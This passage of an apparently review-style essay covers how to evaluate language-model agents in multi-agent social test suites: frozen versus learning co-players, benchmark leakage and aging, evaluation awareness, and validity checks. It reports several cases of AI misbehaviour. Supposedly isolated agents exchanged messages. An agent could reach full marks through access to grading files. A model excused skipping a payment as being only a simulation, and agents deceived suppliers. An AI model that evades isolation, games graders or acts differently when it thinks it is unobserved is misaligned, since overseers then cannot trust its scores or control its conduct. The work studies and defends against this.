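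Suppose a partner's convention earns 2 points per round, a better one earns 3, and the game lasts 20 rounds. An agent that follows the partner from the start scores 40 points. An agent that tries the better convention in the first round scores nothing for that round. If the partner is frozen, this second agent switches to the partner's convention and finishes with 19 × 2 = 38 points. If the partner adapts, it finishes with 19 × 3 = 57. The first agent would rank higher in a suite of frozen partners, although the second does better on average once more than 2 in 19 partners (about 11%) can adapt.

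Training agents for such a suite may make the problem worse. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that an agent trained as the best response to a pool of partners tends to learn one static, all-round policy.

Test results from a frozen population also depend on when the designer froze it. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trained "teacher" models that set problems together with "student" models that solved them, and the lead alternated between the two groups throughout training. The same student could look strong or weak depending on which stage of training its teachers came from. These were reasoning problems, but bargainers who learn each other's tactics could plausibly go through similar cycles.

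The best available compromise is to freeze co-players for a set period and then update them. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) keeps an archive of past opponents that doesn't change within one generation of agents. To decide whether a revised agent is better than the current one, it pairs their runs:

estimated gain = (1/*m*) Σₖ [*u*(new, opponentsₖ, seedₖ) − *u*(old, opponentsₖ, seedₖ)]

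Here *u* is the agent's payoff and *m* is the number of draws from the archive. Both versions face the same opponents with the same random seed, which makes the comparison less noisy. If each version's score has variance σ² and the scores have correlation *r*, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8, this is 0.4σ², compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated scores, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. The saving is probably smaller for conversations, which can diverge after the first different sentence.

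Another option is α-Rank, which *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses to rank strategies by how well they resist displacement in a changing population. Like selection in CoopEval, it changes how common each strategy is but not how any strategy behaves, so it can't replace co-players that learn.

### Channels, roles and aims outside the script

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages. Test scenarios normally leave out this kind of behaviour, because the designer decides in advance who can talk to whom. GovSim's fishers talk in the group chat, and SOTOPIA's characters can't bring in a third person. The designer also limits roles and aims. A GovSim fisher can't become a fisheries inspector, and an agent that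 lost interest in fishing would still be scored on the fish.

A test environment can also contain ways to score well that its designer overlooked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests in which agents carry out tasks such as programming or using websites. In one of them, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task because it had access to the files used for grading.

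Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers also check the parts of the environment that the task shouldn't affect. In a simulated shop, for example, the software could flag emails to anyone who is neither a supplier nor a customer. Designers can also run a less restricted version from time to time and turn what they find into new scenarios. Andon Labs did something similar when it added problems from its real vending machines to Vending-Bench 2. This approach can only cover behaviour that someone has already noticed.

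### How a published suite ages

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, warns that test material can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. A leaked social scenario can reveal the co-players' habits, but it doesn't provide a complete answer key, because the best move depends on what the co-players do.

*PopGen* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with partners can raise an agent's reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play earned an average reward of 134 with their training partners and 63 with held-out partners. Agents trained with FCP, a method that uses a more varied population, earned 157 and 41. The ranking of the two methods reversed with unfamiliar partners, but results varied so much between the five training runs that the reversal could be due to chance.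 In a foraging game, familiarity made almost no difference.

Scores can also rise without a leak because developers keep the versions that score well. Suppose a Concordia entrant uses its daily submissions to try 60 equally good versions, and each public score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest of the 60 scores will be too high by about 0.07, or 2.3 standard deviations. Bean and colleagues compare this kind of overfitting to repeatedly using the same validation set.

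The co-players may also disappear if a developer withdraws the commercial model that plays them. Websites can change too. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in a test called OSWorld, lowering a leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. They advise designers to freeze the whole environment at release. The first version of Vending-Bench doesn't meet this standard because it looks up real wholesalers on the web.

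For co-players, the most reliable solution is to use models that anyone can download and store. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four games, including Prisoner's Dilemma and a hidden-role game called Secret Mafia. The organisers then released a frozen pool of highly ranked agents that had caused few errors, all from a division limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Small models can be strong opponents. One with 8 billion parameters, trained on the games, won the contest's three-game track for models of any size, ahead of an agent based on GPT-5.

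Storing co-players doesn't prevent overfitting, and it gives developers more time to adjust their agents to those co-players. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items hidden, checking for contamination and generating new items. When designers replace a co-player, they should run a few agents with both the old and the new one. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the replacement.

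### Agents that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The paper also summarises a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

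Other studies train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rises with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

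These studies measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and behave differently. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked, provided the models answer honestly. Their transcripts consist largely of short questions and coding sessions, so they provide little evidence about bargaining over fruit. About 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed depended on which model had written them, so models may partly be reacting to writing style.

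A model may easily recognise a test based on conversation. If it has to play Maeve Parsnipvale of Fruitville, it has little reason to believe that the apples are real. This matters if the model would treat a real customer differently. Claude Fable 5 gave a reason to suspect that it might when it excused skipping a payment in Vending-Bench by saying it was in a simulation. The problem doesn't arise in the same form for Melting Pot's reinforcement learners, which have learned only from their games.

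Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Designers could also write realistic and obviously staged versions of the same scenario and compare the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent deceives suppliers in 30 of 100 staged runs and 10 of 100 realistic ones. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.5, so the staging very probably matters. If the two rates were similar, it would be less worrying that the test is recognisable.

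### Do the players have anything at stake?

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) raise an objection that better scenarios alone may not answer. They argue that cooperation is only a problem for agents that could gain by acting against the group. Language models learned to predict text, and a predictor neither gains nor loses from the events it describes. They conclude that populations of such models can reproduce how conventions and opinions spread, but not cooperation, bargaining or punishment, however large the models become.

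Their pilot study placed 540 agents, running on three models, in groups of four that drew on a shared store for eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period, and was permanently removed from the game if its reserve ran out. To survive, it had to take an average of about 13.75 units per period ((8 × 20 − 50)/8). Between 22% and 32% of these agents went bankrupt, depending on the model. The surviving agents in all conditions later stated how much they would take in various situations, and none chose the maximum every time. In a comparable questionnaire for people, about 30% were free riders.

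But the software granted every request in full and the store could never collapse, so no agent could harm another and the study didn't contain the dilemma it described. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study doesn't test cooperation. They think the bankruptcies suggest that agents followed the story of a shared resource and ignored the actual payoffs. Arithmetic mistakes could also explain some of the bankruptcies. The stated rules removed everyone if the store collapsed, so an agent that believed those rules had some reason to hold back.

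Some of the evidence Downes and colleagues cite is also weaker than they suggest. They cite Willis and colleagues' finding that newer models produce worse societies, but the older models in that study had largely failed to write exploitative strategies when asked. In Huynh and colleagues' study, a single instruction telling Claude to care only about its own cash payoff nearly ended its needless contributions, which suggests that wording can have effects that Downes and colleagues might attribute to a lack of stakes.

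The objection is most convincing when researchers use language models to explain why people cooperate. It matters less when they are studying the models themselves, because an agent that lies to suppliers is a problem whether or not it has anything to lose. Downes and colleagues propose training agents in mixed-motive games and letting the consequences shape their policies. Melting Pot's reinforcement learners already learn roughly this way, although their world resets every episode.

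### Checking a suite against the open-ended original

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence of it, and 31.2% included a comparison to a more realistic setting. When a suite is derived from an open-ended world, the obvious comparison is with that world.

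The designer first needs a claim that could turn out to be wrong, such as "Agents that fill the café also attract more guests in the full town." "The café test measures social skill" is too vague to check. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the claim, deciding which changes to test and what would count as preserving the claim, and then reporting how far it holds. It calls for the least evidence when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, more when it is meant to explain a social process, and the most when it informs policy.

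Next, researchers can test the same agents with frozen and with live co-players and compare the rankings. A standard measure is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The Concordia Contest is a rough example, since its finalists faced the organisers' characters first and then one another. Of the 15 pairs among the six agents, 7 had the same order in both Elo rankings and 8 had the opposite order, so tau is −0.07. The first ranking was therefore almost no help in predicting the second. But with only six agents, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.35 for unrelated rankings, so this check needs more agents to be informative.

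The live ranking isn't necessarily better. In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move, while the Prisoner's Dilemma games had no recorded errors. A high rank in Secret Mafia may therefore partly reflect opponents' mistakes.

Changing one frozen element at a time helps show what a result depends on. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They gave the agents the same description of a strategic player, either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the bulleted list lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The format changed the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect.

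Results can vary without indicating a defect. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. As they varied which side held the best-connected positions, between 69% and 76% of weighted interactions stayed within the same camp, so the echo chamber persisted but its strength changed. When they made the initial network slightly less segregated by opinion, the share fell from 54% to 46%. This result limits where the claim applies, because network structure is part of the social process. A persona's format, by contrast, shouldn't matter, so a large effect from changing it suggests that the result depends on how the researchers built the simulation.

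Testing one change at a time can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. A new co-player model and a new persona format might each be harmless alone but change the result together. With two versions of each of the four elements in the table, testing every combination takes 16 conditions, while testing the original and each single change takes five. Designers can run fewer than 16 by testing only the combinations most likely to matter.

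Two very simple agents can reveal further problems. The first does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were meant to be impossible, and the scoring rule only required the agent to leave the database unchanged. The second is a program written to solve the task, which can show that a solution exists.

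Finally, researchers should report how much scores vary, both between runs and between scenarios. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a suite has *S* scenarios with *R* runs each, the standard error of its average score is

√(σ_s²/*S* + σ_r²/(*S* × *R*))

where σ_s is the standard deviation between scenarios and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.1. With 14 scenarios, as in the Concordia final, one run of each gives a standard error of 0.060, and a hundred runs of each only reduce it to 0.054. Running 56 different scenarios once each would reduce it to 0.030.
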